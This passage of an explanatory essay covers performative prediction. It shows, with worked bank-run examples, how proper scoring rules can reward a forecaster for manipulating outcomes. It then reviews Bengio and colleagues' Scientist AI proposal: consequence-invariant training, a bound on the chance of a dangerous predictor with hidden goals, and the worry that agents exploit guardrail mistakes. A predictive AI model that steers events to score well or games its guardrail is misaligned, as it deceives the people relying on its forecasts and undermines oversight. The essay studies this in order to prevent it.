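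The usual proof of propriety excludes this case because it assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper, quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation when the assumption fails. He also constructed a class of rules that avoids the problem in his model, which includes audits.

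Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a more general account. They write f(q) for the probability of the event after the forecaster reports q. A report is a fixed point if f(q) = q, so that it is accurate once people have reacted to it. In their version of the bank example,

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

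which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. We can use the formula to work out the expected loss for these and the two extreme reports:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The report with the best expected score is 100%, even though the true probability is still lower after the report has frightened the depositors. Exaggerating adds only a small penalty under the Brier score, and here it also makes the outcome more predictable.

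The problem doesn't require several fixed points. Suppose raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability by a constant a points. Setting the slope of the expected Brier loss to zero gives

q − f(q) = a(q − ½),

so the best report is wrong unless it happens to be 50%, or the forecast has no influence. With a = 0.3 and a single fixed point at 60%, the forecaster does best to report 67.5%, which makes the true probability 62.25%.

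Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases like this. If the influence on a yes-or-no event is limited, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as we like. But the penalty for a given error must then be vastly larger at some probabilities than at others, and the rule still favors some fixed points over others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case. In their simulation of the Brier score on 948 random problems with five outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10.

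Their alternative is to treat the true probability as fixed while improving the forecast. The forecaster reports q, learns f(q), reports that next, and repeats. If the reports settle, they settle at a fixed point that nobody selected for its score. In the bank example, though, the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive, because a forecaster who starts just above 60% ends at 90% and one who starts just below 60% ends at 10%.

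### Training without feedback from consequences

Scientist AI is meant to avoid the incentive through what Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. The dataset stays fixed during training, and nothing in training may reward or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. This rules out even choosing among saved versions by how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be. The results of those forecasts can enter a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

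The predictor still has to account for how people will react, or its forecasts will be wrong. So it learns to answer conditional questions such as "If the published forecast were 60%, how likely would a run be?" The 60% is part of the question, so the correct answer, f(60%), doesn't depend on the predictor's output, as long as nobody acts on this intermediate output. An ordinary proper score would again reward the right probability.

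A separate program then looks for a forecast that would remain accurate after publication, and in the bank example it finds 10%, 60% and 90%. It must choose one by an explicit rule that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the least committal forecast, which would presumably be 60%. The later paper also allows choosing the forecast that leads to less harm, which would be 10%. If no forecast would remain accurate, the program can publish the one that comes closest. The system still influences the bank, but a person has written the rule for choosing the forecast.

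Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these conditional questions accurately is an open problem. The newspaper publishes only one forecast, so there is no data on what would have happened if it had published a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect results and adding those results to the training data.

They also formally define consequence invariance. Roughly, training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by swapping futures that are equivalent under the prior. They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a number line. If the predictor forecasts a probability between 25% and 75% that the marker will move right, that becomes the actual probability. Left and right are equivalent under the prior, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't use its forecasts to steer the marker toward +5 from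 both sides without steering it equally toward −5.

The definition doesn't stop a predictor from steering the marker toward zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero where it is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this but don't analyze how many real situations have enough symmetry for the definition to help. The definition also restricts only the training process, so a partly trained predictor can still favor one direction by accident.

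### What Bengio and colleagues prove

Their main safety theorem concerns such accidents. They sort all possible predictors by training loss and call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. The theorem says that

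probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines if we assume that C exists, but it doesn't show that the product of R and C is small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a predictor that misunderstood "harm" could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had that misunderstanding,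 the share would be 1%. They count such a shared misunderstanding as dangerous but argue only informally that it is rare, so the argument about meaning matters for safety as well as accuracy.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior Pₙ is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The predictor rarely expresses confidence that Pₙ doesn't share | Proved, if training brings it close to Pₙ on nearly all questions |
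| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C exists |
| C and R are small | Argued informally |
| Unobserved statements have their intended meanings | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| Pₙ recognizes the relevant dangers | Assumed |

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised the objection that a predictor is too easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask how likely each action is to achieve a goal, then take the one most likely to succeed. Bengio agreed and said he wants to build agents this way. He argued that training the agent and its guardrail together could stop the agent from exploiting the guardrail's mistakes. The 2026 theorem covers the predictor's own hidden goals, but not agents built on top of it or people who misuse it.

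Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, only proposes them. In the interview, Bengio said that LawZero planned to start with a rough version that probably wouldn't satisfy all the mathematical conditions. The paper suggests retraining an existing language model on contextualized data to see whether its honesty and reasoning improve. It also suggests searching predictors with similar training losses for dangerous ones. This search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim.
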